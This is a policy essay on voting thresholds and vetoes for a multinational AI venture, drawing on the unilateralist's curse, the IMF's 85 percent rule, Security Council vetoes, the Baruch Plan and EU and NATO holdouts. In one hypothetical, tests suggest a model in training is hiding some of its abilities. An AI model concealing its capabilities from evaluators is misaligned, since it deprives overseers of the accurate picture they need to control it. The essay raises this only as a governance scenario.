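In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but argues that society already manages the problem in most areas. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to detect the dangers. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, but it would be a mistake to discourage them all, because society benefits from the few who succeed.

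Weight release has no equivalent of those later trials. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of disaster, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three. His argument therefore counts against requiring a supermajority for everything a venture does, but hardly against requiring one for publishing weights.

A different objection is that rational people would correct for the curse on their own. Suppose each of nine members can publish alone, and one of them has evidence in favour of publishing. Its decision matters only if the other eight stay silent. If they would have published whenever their own evidence was favourable, their silence means all eight have unfavourable evidence, so the member should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, silence no longer reveals anything, and the member again has a reason to publish.

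The consistent solution is for each member with favourable evidence to publish only some of the time. If harmful releases and missed good ones are equally bad, and each member is wrong 10 percent of the time, the right frequency is 29 percent. Harmful releases then go ahead 23 percent of the time instead of 61 percent, and the members miss 6.5 percent of good releases. Letting one named member decide for everyone would do better, with both error rates at 10 percent, and a simple majority vote would lower both to 0.09 percent.

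Self-restraint does even worse if a harmful release is 100 times as bad as a missed good one. A member that is only 90 percent sure should then never publish alone, so the nine members would release nothing. A six-of-nine vote, by contrast, would safely approve 99 percent of good releases. Members who act alone can correct for being too optimistic, but they can't learn what the others know. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that real people would do such calculations.

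### Has acting alone mostly done good?

The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record supports people who act without permission. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, and Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. It also argues that social pressure and punishment already discourage such people, so a principle of conformity would only add to the obstacles.

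Bostrom and his co-authors largely concede the history. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), even calls it embarrassing that their principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. Humanity may also have been lucky. If most of these acts were in effect one big bet on science and innovation, their many successes are weaker evidence than they look.

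The essay's examples don't fit weight release very well. Schindler and Tubman opposed people whose values they rejected, whereas the model is about people who share a goal but disagree about how to achieve it. The essay also cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a 1983 warning of American missiles as a false alarm. He prevented an action instead of taking one, so his case supports vetoes if anything. The essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, though it considers well-meaning individuals a minor part of that problem.

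The 2013 version raises a concern that applies more directly to a joint venture. Helping a group coordinate is bad for everyone else if the group is already too powerful, as with a cartel of mafia bosses that would collapse if any of them left. Nine governments could use their release rule to keep a useful model for themselves, or to hide evidence that a model is dangerous. The paper also discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. His colleagues who had access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak, while many outsiders would have supported it. A venture could reduce this danger by requiring a supermajority to publish weights while leaving its staff free to report safety problems to outsiders.

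### Strategic voting under unanimity

The nine-member calculation also assumes that members vote according to their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, challenge this assumption for juries. In their model, strategic voting under a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, although most people expect the rule to protect innocent defendants while acquitting more guilty ones. A larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person.

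The same thing can happen when all nine members must approve a release. Suppose Canada's evidence suggests that a release would be harmful. Canada's vote matters only if the other eight vote yes. If those eight vote according to their evidence, their favourable judgements outweigh Canada's unfavourable one, and the odds are 4.8 million to 1 that the release is good. Canada should conclude that it is probably mistaken and vote yes. But the other members can reason in the same way, so a member that votes yes may not have favourable evidence.

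Suppose again that a harmful release is 100 times as bad as a blocked good one. Under unanimity, the members reach a stable outcome when each one with unfavourable evidence votes yes 33 percent of the time. They then let through 0.025 percent of harmful releases and block 46 percent of good ones. Under a six-of-nine rule, no member would gain by voting against its own evidence at this ratio, so the members still let through 0.006 percent of harmful releases and block 0.8 percent of good ones. Unanimity is meant to prevent harmful releases, but here it lets more of them through and also blocks more good ones.

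*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) replies that real jurors talk to each other, and that a jury that cannot agree may cause a mistrial instead of an acquittal. With either feature added to the model, jurors can have good reason to vote honestly under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. An AI venture could copy both features by holding an informal poll before the vote and allowing members to propose a blocked release again. The poll would help only if members answered honestly, and a member that is much more cautious than the rest, or expects to profit from the release, may prefer to misreport its evidence. Feddersen said that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought, according to Chen (2002).

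Laboratory evidence suggests that this is a practical problem. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) found that the strategic model predicted their subjects' behaviour fairly well, and that groups did better with majority rule plus a veto than with unanimity. Under majority rule plus a veto, a proposal passes if a majority supports it and nobody vetoes it, so members can vote no without blocking it. Under unanimity, every no vote is a veto, so a member with mild doubts must either block the release or hide those doubts. A venture that wants to keep individual vetoes could separate no votes from vetoes and ask members to veto only when they have strong evidence of danger.

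## The IMF's 85 percent rule and the US veto

The United States can veto major decisions at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, because of its share of the votes. The UN Charter names the countries that can veto Security Council resolutions, but the IMF's charter, the Articles of Agreement, sets a threshold of 85 percent of the votes for major decisions. The United States has 16.49 percent, according to figures that Petróczy took from the IMF's website, which leaves the other 190 members with 83.51 percent, short of the threshold.

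### Which decisions need which majority

A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the sum it commits to the IMF. The IMF counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that it issues to members, who can exchange it for currencies such as the dollar. Each member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, plus a small fixed number of basic votes.

Most IMF decisions need only a majority of the votes cast. Some need 70 or 85 percent of all the votes that exist, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Gold (1976), then the IMF's General Counsel, writes in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* that the 70 percent majority is generally for operational decisions that are more than routine, and the 85 percent majority is for decisions that matter more to the international monetary system. He adds that no single principle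 explains everything on the 85 percent list.

The examples of special majorities below come mostly from the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016).

| Majority needed | Examples | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | Approving a loan, extending a deadline for consent | Half of the votes cast |
| 70% of all votes | Setting the interest rate on SDRs, suspending a member's voting rights | More than 30% |
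| 85% of all votes | Changing quotas, creating SDRs, selling gold, expelling a member, amending the Articles | More than 15% |

Three fifths of the members must also accept any amendment. The United States can therefore lose a vote on a loan but could block its own expulsion. Its influence over loans is informal. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that US allies tend to get better terms.

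Groups of members can also block major decisions if together they hold more than 15 percent of the vote. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy can do this with their combined 16.39 percent, but China, India, Russia and Brazil fall short with 13.52 percent. Boston University (2025) therefore describes the 85 percent rule as an effective veto for both the United States and Europe.

Petróczy's Banzhaf figures, which assume random voting, put the United States at 2.91 percent of the total power under an 85 percent threshold, the same as Japan, China and Germany. In real negotiations, however, the United States can block a decision alone, while Japan has to find partners first.

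### How 80 percent became 85

The IMF's early Articles required four fifths of the votes to change quotas. Amending the Articles required four fifths of the votes and the approval of three fifths of the members. The United States had more than 20 percent of the votes, so it could veto either change.

The First Amendment, in force from July 1969, created SDRs and introduced the 85 percent majority. This threshold applied to creating SDRs and to quota changes that followed a general review, which the IMF must hold at least every five years. Other quota changes still needed 80 percent. The amendment's full text appears in the New Zealand Parliament's *International Finance Agreements Amendment Act 1968* (1968).

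One account of the higher figure is that the European Community states wanted a joint veto over the new asset. The amendment contains no explanation of the rule, so the evidence for this motive is indirect. The United States didn't need the change, since it still held 20.75 percent of the votes in 1976 and could already block at 80 percent. The change helped only groups with between 15 and 20 percent, and the six Community states, with about a sixth of the votes, were the obvious one. This makes the account plausible but doesn't prove that they asked for the change.

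There is much better evidence for a second account, in which the United States later had the threshold raised to protect its veto. In the quota review that ended in 1976, members agreed to double the major oil exporters' share without reducing that of other developing countries, so the industrial countries had to give up votes. According to Gold, the United States finally accepted a cut in its voting share from 20.75 to 19.96 percent on the understanding that the remaining 80 percent thresholds, including the one for amendments, would rise to 85.

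Gold explains that new members might otherwise have diluted the American share until it fell below the blocking level. But his figures suggest that the United States, with 19.96 percent of the votes, would have lost its veto immediately under the old threshold, because the other members held 80.04 percent. Although the deal reduced the American share, the new threshold increased the margin by which the United States could block a decision from 0.75 to 4.96 percentage points.

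The higher threshold took effect with the Second Amendment in 1978. The US share has kept falling, to 17.56 percent by 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund (IMF) Reform* (1999), and to 16.49 percent today, which is 1.49 points above the 15 percent mark that protects the veto. The Congressional Research Service describes the decline as a choice that let new countries join and reduced America's financial commitment while protecting its veto. The veto would disappear if the total number of votes grew by about 10 percent and other countries received all the new ones, but the United States can block any general quota increase that would do this, as well as any amendment to lower the threshold.

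### Blocking a proposal before it reaches a vote

The number of proposals the United States has formally voted down is a poor measure of its veto, because the IMF's procedures discourage putting doomed proposals to a vote. Under the First Amendment to the IMF's Articles, the Managing Director must consult members and find broad support before proposing to create SDRs. A plan that the United States firmly opposes should fail at that stage.

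*Special Drawing Rights Reconsidered* (Truman 2024) recounts that the IMF has created SDRs in only four rounds, which began around 1970 and in 1979, 2009 and 2021. The gap of nearly three decades before 2009 shows how rarely an institution might use a power that requires such wide agreement. It doesn't prove that the United States obstructed allocations, since any group with more than 15 percent of the votes could have blocked one, and members may not have wanted one.

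The veto also influences which quota changes members propose. No country's quota can change without its consent, so an overrepresented member can refuse a cut. Members usually shift shares by increasing total quotas and giving some countries more of the increase than others. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) points out that any significant redistribution therefore needs a general increase, which the United States must approve. At the time, the first Trump administration had signalled that it wanted no change.

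In 2023, the members agreed to raise quotas by 50 percent and leave voting shares unchanged. The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, criticised this outcome for preserving the American veto and making later redistribution harder (*Gita Gopinath's departure rekindles debate about US exorbitant influence at IMF*, 2025). Nordquist and Christoph report that both the United States and Japan are reluctant to increase China's role substantially (*Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, 2024). China has only 6.08 percent of the votes but had 17.7 percent of the world economy in 2024, and a voting share that matched its economic share would give it a veto.

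There is a case for the veto, however. Truman, a former US Treasury official, recalls arguing against making the veto the main selling point when the government asked Congress for IMF money, which suggests some of his colleagues thought it helped persuade Congress. Petróczy also cites a model by Blomberg and Broz in which rich countries contribute more when their contributions buy votes. A large contributor to an AI venture might similarly refuse to pay for a data centre without a veto over its use. Gold mentions another benefit of a high threshold, which is that members are more likely to follow a recommendation when 85 percent of the votes support it.

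### Congress as a second veto

In December 2010, the IMF's Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, approved a plan to double total quotas to about 477 billion SDRs. The plan would also move more than 6 percent of quota shares to fast-growing economies and underrepresented members, and change how the IMF forms its Executive Board, which runs its daily business. Quota changes need 85 percent of the total voting power, so the US governor must have voted in favour.

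After the governors' vote, 113 members with 85 percent of the votes still had to formally accept the Executive Board reform, because it amended the Articles. The quota increases could not start until they did. American law requires Congress to approve any such amendment, so Congress has a veto "by extension", as the Congressional Research Service put it in 1999.

Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015. By 21 January 2016, 149 members with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017). It took effect five days later. The IMF had planned to finish the next quota review by January 2014, two years before the reform from the previous review took effect.

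The delay wasn't necessary to protect the American veto. An IMF (2010) table showed that the reform would reduce the US share only from 16.73 to 16.48 percent. The US government had agreed to the plan, but Congress could hold it up by not voting on it.

Other countries' parliaments can also be slow, but under the IMF's rules most of them can't delay the other members. According to the IMF (2025), two members had still not consented to their own quota increases from the 2010 package in October 2025, nearly a decade after the increases took effect for others. A national legislature has a veto only if the institution can't reach its threshold without that country. Under a unanimity rule, every legislature whose approval a government needed would have one.

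The IMF repeatedly extended the period in which members could consent to the offer, at first by six months at a time. Each extension needed only a majority of the votes cast, while restarting the whole negotiation would have taken another 85 percent vote.

Congress is now holding up the 50 percent quota increase that the governors approved in December 2023. The increase can take effect only after members with at least 85 percent of quotas consent, and the United States needs authorisation from Congress to consent. The Biden administration requested that authorisation in its budget for 2025 and the Trump administration in its budget for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). The IMF extended the deadline again in May 2026. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was still working to secure approval, according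 to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

### The negotiations in 2026

The next chance to change voting shares is the 17th general review, which Nordquist and Christoph expect to end in 2028. They warn that members will see the result as illegitimate if it leaves the shares and the quota formula unchanged. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026), the review can't conclude until Congress approves the funding agreed in the previous one.

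In April 2026, the IMF published the *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* for these talks. They call for quota shares that better reflect the world economy, but also for gradual reform that avoids excessive change in any member's share in a single review. They don't mention the 85 percent rule. The last principle is that all members should carry out agreed reforms in a timely manner, but it includes no deadline or penalty.

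In his October statement, Bessent accepted that any realignment should reflect members' positions in the world economy and use a new formula. He also said that the IMF has enough resources and that future reviews should depend on whether it needs more. These views could conflict, because quota shares normally shift only when total quotas grow. The United States could therefore support redistribution in principle and still block it by insisting that the IMF needs no more money.

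Countries that want more votes can found a new institution. The Congressional Research Service notes that China's frustration with its voting share is widely seen as one reason it founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has a veto. But China stayed in the IMF, where the United States still has its veto.

### What an AI venture could learn

The IMF adopted the 85 percent rule for a new reserve asset under a system of fixed exchange rates, and has kept the rule even though that system collapsed in 1973. An AI venture might likewise give its largest founder a blocking share because it supplies most of the chips. If other members later supplied more, the founder could still veto any amendment that reduced its power. Forethought's draft would give the United States this veto.

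A venture could avoid this by giving the threshold an end date. For example, a threshold of 75 percent for raising the limit on training runs could fall to 60 percent after five years, unless members who wanted to preserve the veto won a vote to keep it at 75. A founder might refuse to join on those terms, but it would at least have to negotiate how long the veto lasts as well as whether it exists.

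Drafters should also expect founders to defend their vetoes when new members join. Suppose a founder has 36 percent of the votes and major decisions require two thirds. If a share sale would reduce its stake to 32 percent, it could demand a 70 percent threshold in return for agreeing to the sale. Blocking a decision would then take more than 30 percent of the votes, so the founder would keep its veto, but any other group with that share would have one too. Letting a simple majority approve share sales would take this bargaining power away from any founder without a majority.

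The IMF's First Amendment offers a precedent for a veto that works in only one direction. Raising the planned rate of SDR creation in response to unexpected events required 85 percent of the votes, but lowering it did not. An AI venture could copy this by requiring a supermajority to raise its limit on computing power and a simple majority to lower it. A large member could then block faster scaling on its own but would need allies to block a slowdown.

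National legislatures are harder to plan for. A founding treaty could list the decisions that governments may take without new legislation, and members could approve several years of funding in advance. Otherwise, one legislature might delay tighter security rules for model weights by years, while the venture kept training under the old rules. But by approving decisions and funding in advance, legislators would give up influence over models whose abilities they could not yet know.

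### Where the comparison fails

The IMF can usually tolerate delays in decisions that require an 85 percent majority. When its members were slow to raise quotas, it could still lend money borrowed from them under separate agreements. The 2023 quota increase would largely replace such borrowing, so its delay affects how the IMF funds itself more than how much it can lend. Loans to countries in crisis are more urgent, and they need only a simple majority.

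An AI venture can't cleanly separate urgent decisions from those with lasting consequences. Stopping a dangerous training run may be urgent, and failing to stop it may do permanent harm. If stopping it required 85 percent of the vote, the run could continue while members negotiated.

A delayed decision also loses value faster in AI than at the IMF. The 2010 quota reform took five years to take effect and still did most of what it was meant to do. Five years is longer than the time since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. After a similar delay, permission to release a model would probably be of little use, and an order to pause its training would come too late.

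## The Security Council veto and its paralysis

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the UN Security Council under the UN Charter, and each can block almost any Council action, including imposing sanctions and authorising force. The Council is the best precedent for an AI venture between powers that distrust each other because its permanent members include rivals who have sat on it together for decades.

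### How Article 27 works

Under Article 27, quoted in the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, each of the fifteen members has one vote, and a decision on substance needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member blocks a decision only by voting no, although the text read literally requires all five to vote yes. A permanent member can therefore abstain to let a decision through without endorsing it. In 2020, the Council adopted a resolution with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, according to SCProcedure's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*.

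Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members, and no member can veto them. But members may disagree about whether a question is procedural, and permanent members have sometimes used vetoes to settle that point first. The UK Government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) calls this the "double veto". It also explains that a permanent member's no vote generally doesn't count as a veto if the proposal would not have received nine votes anyway.

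If every member voted yes or no, 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of votes would pass a substantive decision, so the Council's power to act, in Coleman's sense, is 2.6 percent. Without the vetoes, the nine-vote threshold would allow 9,949 combinations, or 30 percent. The 2.6 percent figure understates how easily members can agree, because they can also abstain.

### How often the five have used it

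SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counted 320 vetoes on 265 proposals up to 7 April 2026, excluding two vetoes cast in private votes on choosing a Secretary-General. Russia and China jointly vetoed another draft in September, and Russia vetoed one alone in October. That makes at least 323 vetoes on 267 proposals.

| Permanent member | Vetoes before 1990 | Vetoes from 1990 to October 2026 |
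|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 114 | 44 |
| United States | 67 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

The Soviet Union cast most of the early vetoes, 51 of them to keep applicants out of a UN in which the West had a majority. The United States cast none until 1970, by which time decolonisation had changed the membership. Since then, the United States has used the veto more than any other member, most often on behalf of Israel, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). The same study found that permanent members blocked 30 drafts in the 25 years to 2014 and 37 in the following ten. They blocked seven in 2024, the most since 1986.

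The Council still adopts far more resolutions than it blocks. The one it adopted on Western Sahara in October 2025 was its 2,797th, so it had passed more than ten for every proposal that a veto stopped. The paralysis mostly affects conflicts that involve a permanent member or its ally.

### Western Sahara and Iran

Morocco annexed most of Western Sahara after Spain left in the 1970s. From 1991, a UN mission monitored a ceasefire there and was supposed to prepare a referendum on independence. In October 2025, the Council extended the mission for a year, with Russia and China abstaining (United Nations, 2025). A year later, the United States proposed closing the mission on 30 April 2027 and endorsing autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the only feasible solution. The draft won 11 votes, but Russia vetoed it on 30 October (The Rio Times, *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11*, 2026).

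Russia then proposed a simple one-year extension. Three members voted for it, one voted against and eleven abstained, so the United States didn't need its veto. Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the mission's mandate ran out the next day. Both drafts would have kept the mission going for at least another six months, but the mandate lapsed because it had an end date and any extension needed a vote.

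When the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it gave parties to the deal a way to restore them, known as snapback. The sanctions would stay lifted by default until a party reported a serious breach. They would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wanted them back could veto that resolution. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in 2025. Two drafts that would have stopped or delayed the sanctions won only four votes each, according to SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025), too few to pass even without a veto.

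Sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, along with a panel of experts to monitor them. The panel's mandate needed renewal after a year, but on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew it, although eleven members voted in favour. The sanctions remain in force without the panel (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). Russia and China can't lift them because the Western powers would veto that.

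### Vetoes that leave no record

A country that expects a veto may rewrite its draft or never put it to a vote, which diplomats call a hidden or pocket veto. In spring 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Bahrain proposed a resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz. Gulf states had wanted permission to use force, but the text put to the vote no longer included it, according to Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The final version encouraged countries to coordinate defensive measures such as escorts for merchant ships. Its supporters had repeatedly weakened it in the hope that Russia and China would abstain, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait* (2026), but both vetoed it on 7 April.

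If they had abstained, the veto count would have stayed the same, even though a veto threat had removed the most important part of the draft. Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where explicit or implied threats prevented meaningful action. It suggests that a think tank record such threats systematically, but admits this would be hard because written evidence usually exists only for drafts that members expected to pass.

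The number of vetoes can also overstate the Council's paralysis. Russia's diplomats argue that a draft's sponsors often provoke a veto to make an opponent look bad. This explanation is self-serving, since Russia has cast the most vetoes, but it is plausible for some drafts that had no chance of passing.

### Protection for the powers and their clients

The League of Nations, which preceded the United Nations, let any member of its council block action, and the United States never joined. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the major powers insisted on vetoes for themselves alone. They argued that they could not be expected to act on a matter as serious as peace and security because of a decision they had opposed. Smaller states objected that this violated the equality of states and would make the power relations of 1945 permanent. The American senator Tom Connally replied that if they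 defeated the veto, they would also be tearing up the Charter, and he tore up his copy.

One argument for the veto is that a power that can block decisions against itself has less reason to leave the UN, and all five permanent seats are still occupied. Another is that if the Council could order military action against Russia or the United States, carrying out the order might start the kind of war that the UN exists to prevent. Both benefits are hard to prove, since a permanent seat has other advantages and nuclear weapons also discourage such wars. But the Soviet Union did find that staying away had a disadvantage. Its delegate was boycotting the Council when North Korea invaded the South in 1950, so he could not veto the Council's approval of military help for South Korea.

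Russia also says the veto forces members to compromise, and there is some evidence for this. After Russia vetoed an extension of aid deliveries into Syria in July 2022, the Council soon agreed on another version. A year later, however, Russia vetoed another renewal.

Critics of the veto argue that its holders use it to protect themselves and their allies. In 1956, France and the United Kingdom vetoed draft resolutions on the Suez crisis while they were preparing to attack Egypt. In 1989, both joined the United States in vetoing a condemnation of the US invasion of Panama. In 2022, Russia vetoed a draft deploring its invasion of Ukraine, and it has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011. In June and September 2025, the United States vetoed drafts on the war in Gaza that the other fourteen members supported, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025).

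Article 27 partly limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on settling it peacefully. The rule doesn't cover sanctions or force, so a permanent member can always veto enforcement against itself. Even where the rule applies, members have mostly stopped following it. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, then 16 violations by 1990. The Charter doesn't define a party to a dispute, and the other permanent members have little reason to insist that one abstain, since they might have to abstain next.

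### Attempts to soften the veto

Removing the veto would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members, so reformers have tried to work around it. After the Soviet delegate returned in 1950 and began blocking action on Korea, the General Assembly passed the Uniting for Peace resolution. When the permanent members disagree, the resolution lets any nine Council members refer a crisis to the Assembly, where no country has a veto. The referral counts as a procedural decision, so the permanent members can't veto it. The Council has referred crises this way eight times, most recently over Ukraine in 2022, and the Assembly has invoked the procedure itself five times.

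The Assembly can only recommend action, so it could not enforce its demands that Russia return deported Ukrainian children and that fighting stop in Gaza. Its recommendations can still have an effect when willing countries carry them out. Six months after the Assembly called for a register of war damage in Ukraine, the Council of Europe set one up.

Since April 2022, the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the matter. The vetoing country does not have to explain itself, though every one had chosen to speak through the end of 2025. At the debate on the Hormuz veto, China's ambassador said that resolutions must not license the use of force, while the United States accused the two countries of shielding Iran, according to the United Nations' *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO*. The rule has made vetoes more public,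 but the seven drafts blocked in 2024 suggest that embarrassment doesn't deter the countries that veto most often.

Voluntary pledges have had even less effect on those countries. In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that permanent members not use the veto in cases of mass atrocities. France is the only permanent member among the 107 states that have endorsed the idea. A separate code of conduct has 130 supporters, including France and the United Kingdom. Neither country has cast a veto since 1989, and the three permanent members that still cast them have not joined either pledge.

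### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, governments argued about whether vetoes should apply to the international control of atomic energy. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. The UN had set up an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the eleven countries then on the Council, plus Canada. On 14 June, the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for an international Atomic Development Authority.

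The authority would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material, and would license safer work, such as research. This design came from an earlier American report by a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The group doubted that inspectors could reliably tell a peaceful national plant from a military one. If the authority alone could run such plants, any plant outside its control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The group also wanted to spread the authority's plants among countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would alert the others without gaining a decisive advantage.

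Baruch added penalties for countries that held a bomb or material for one, seized the authority's plants, interfered with its work, or ran dangerous projects without permission. He insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", but he did not propose to abolish the veto on other subjects. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only after the system of control and punishment was working.

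Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons, then destroy all existing bombs within three months after it took effect. Governments would punish violators under their own laws. He rejected any weakening of the veto. The Soviet Union had only one ally on the commission, Poland, and expected an authority with a Western majority to gain control over its mines and power plants while the United States still had bombs. The Americans objected that Gromyko's plan would disarm them without a reliable way to check whether others were secretly building weapons.

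The two sides moved closer on inspection, though the Soviet Union never accepted international ownership. In December, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said the veto would not apply to the inspectors' everyday work. In 1947, the Soviet Union proposed an international commission that could inspect national plants and decide by majority. Only the Security Council could punish a violator, however, and the veto would still apply there.

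On 30 December 1946, the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan, including the rule against vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority could approve a plan but could not make the Soviet Union join it, and by May 1948 the commission had reported that it was deadlocked. On 22 June, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on the commission's findings, according to the veto list in the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that November, but the endorsement had no effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

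The veto was probably not the main reason the talks failed. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and might not have accepted any plan that stopped it. If Baruch had dropped his demand, the two sides would still have disagreed about ownership and who should disarm first. Acheson thought the demand added little, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. The stronger defence of Baruch's position is that a violator could have vetoed even a formal finding of guilt, making it harder for the others to organise a response.

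### Two rivals with vetoes in an AI venture

Suppose two rival powers, A and B, run an AI venture with seven smaller countries. A decision needs six of the nine votes, and A and B can each veto it. If every member voted yes or no at random, a proposal would pass in 64 of the 512 possible combinations, compared with 130 if neither A nor B had a veto.

A proposes to publish the weights of a model, and all the smaller countries agree. The vote is eight to one, but B vetoes the release because it fears that criminals will use the model for cyberattacks, and the weights stay private. Next, tests suggest that a model in training at A's data centre is hiding some of its abilities. B proposes an emergency limit that would halt the run, and the smaller countries agree. The vote is again eight to one, but A vetoes the limit because it believes the tests are wrong, or because it wants the model, and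 the run continues.

B vetoed permission to release weights and A vetoed a restriction on training, so the rule was cautious about release and permissive about training. B might also never put its proposed limit on training to a vote. If A threatened a veto, B could offer a weaker version that required only extra reporting, and A could veto that too, as Russia and China did with the draft on Hormuz.

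The Council's experience suggests three ways to stop A from winning by default. One is to give approval for the run an end date, so that A needs B's consent to continue. But B could then refuse renewal over something unrelated. Disputes do spread this way at the Council. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that, by August 2026, a quarrel over sanctions on Iran had kept the Council from agreeing on who would chair its committees for eight months. It would also be dangerous to put an end date on the inspectors' mandate, because A could veto its renewal and keep training without them. Approvals to train should therefore expire, while safety limits and inspectors' mandates should continue until the members vote to end them.

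A second possibility is a version of snapback, in which a formal complaint triggers the emergency limit and only a vote can lift it. The 30 days that the Iran deal allowed would be too long for a dangerous training run, so the limit would have to apply immediately. But then B could stop any of A's runs with a false complaint and veto every attempt to restart it. The drafters could require two or three countries to make the complaint together, though B's allies might join a false one.

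| Decision | Who wants it | If nothing passes | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's weights | A | The weights stay private | B |
| Impose an emergency limit on A's run | B | The run continues | A |
| Renew an approval that is about to expire | A | The run stops | B |
| Lift a limit that a complaint has triggered | A | The run stays halted | B |
| Renew the mandate of inspectors at A's data centre | B | The inspectors leave | A |

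The third option, which Forethought's draft doesn't include, is to take away A's vote when the decision concerns A's own conduct. The UN's version failed partly because nobody had the job of deciding who was a party to a dispute. A venture could give that job to a court or define the affected member as the one hosting the run. It would also need to lower the threshold or exclude A from the total, because otherwise A's missing vote would count against the limit.

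A would probably resist the second and third options, for much the same reasons that the Soviet Union resisted the Baruch Plan. Iran had no veto when the Council agreed to snapback, whereas A would be accepting a procedure that its main rival could use against it. A might agree if the rule exposed B's data centres to the same risk, but B could hardly offer that if all the large runs took place in A's territory. Even if A agreed, its government could still refuse to stop a run that the limit made illegal, and the other members would have to decide whether to leave, impose sanctions or accept the violation.

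## Holdouts under EU unanimity and NATO consensus

A holdout is a government that withholds its consent to a release because the others need it, and changes its vote when it gets a better offer. It may have nothing against the release. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which a government blocks a release because it has misjudged the danger and should change its vote when it sees better evidence. The EU requires all 27 members to agree on sanctions, most other foreign policy and its long-term budget. NATO never votes and acts only if no ally objects. Both have had holdouts in recent years.

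### What the last signature is worth

Suppose nine members of an AI venture would each gain €100 million from releasing a model, and the release needs all nine to agree. Eight have signed, but nobody gains anything until the ninth does, so its signature is worth €900 million, nine times its own benefit. The other eight would rather pay it any amount less than €800 million than lose the release. If the ninth member takes half of the total gain and the other eight share the other half, the ninth ends up with €450 million, made up of its own €100 million and a €350 million payment from the others.

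The ninth member has contributed no more than the others. It only signed last, which gives all nine a reason to wait. If each asked for €350 million, the demands would total €3.15 billion, three and a half times what the release is worth, and the release might never happen even though everybody wants it.

The price a holdout can demand depends heavily on what the others can do without it. If the eight could release a reduced version alone and gain €90 million each, they would have €720 million without the ninth member and €800 million with it, so they would pay at most €80 million. The price also depends on how long each side can wait. If every month of delay costs each member €5 million, the eight together lose €40 million a month and the holdout loses €5 million. A member that expected no gain from the release loses nothing by waiting, so it can hold out longest.

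Lowering the threshold from unanimity by a single vote can greatly weaken holdouts' bargaining power. If eight of nine votes are enough and two members haven't signed, the other seven need only one of them. Each holdout can undercut the other, so the payment for signing falls towards zero unless the two act together.

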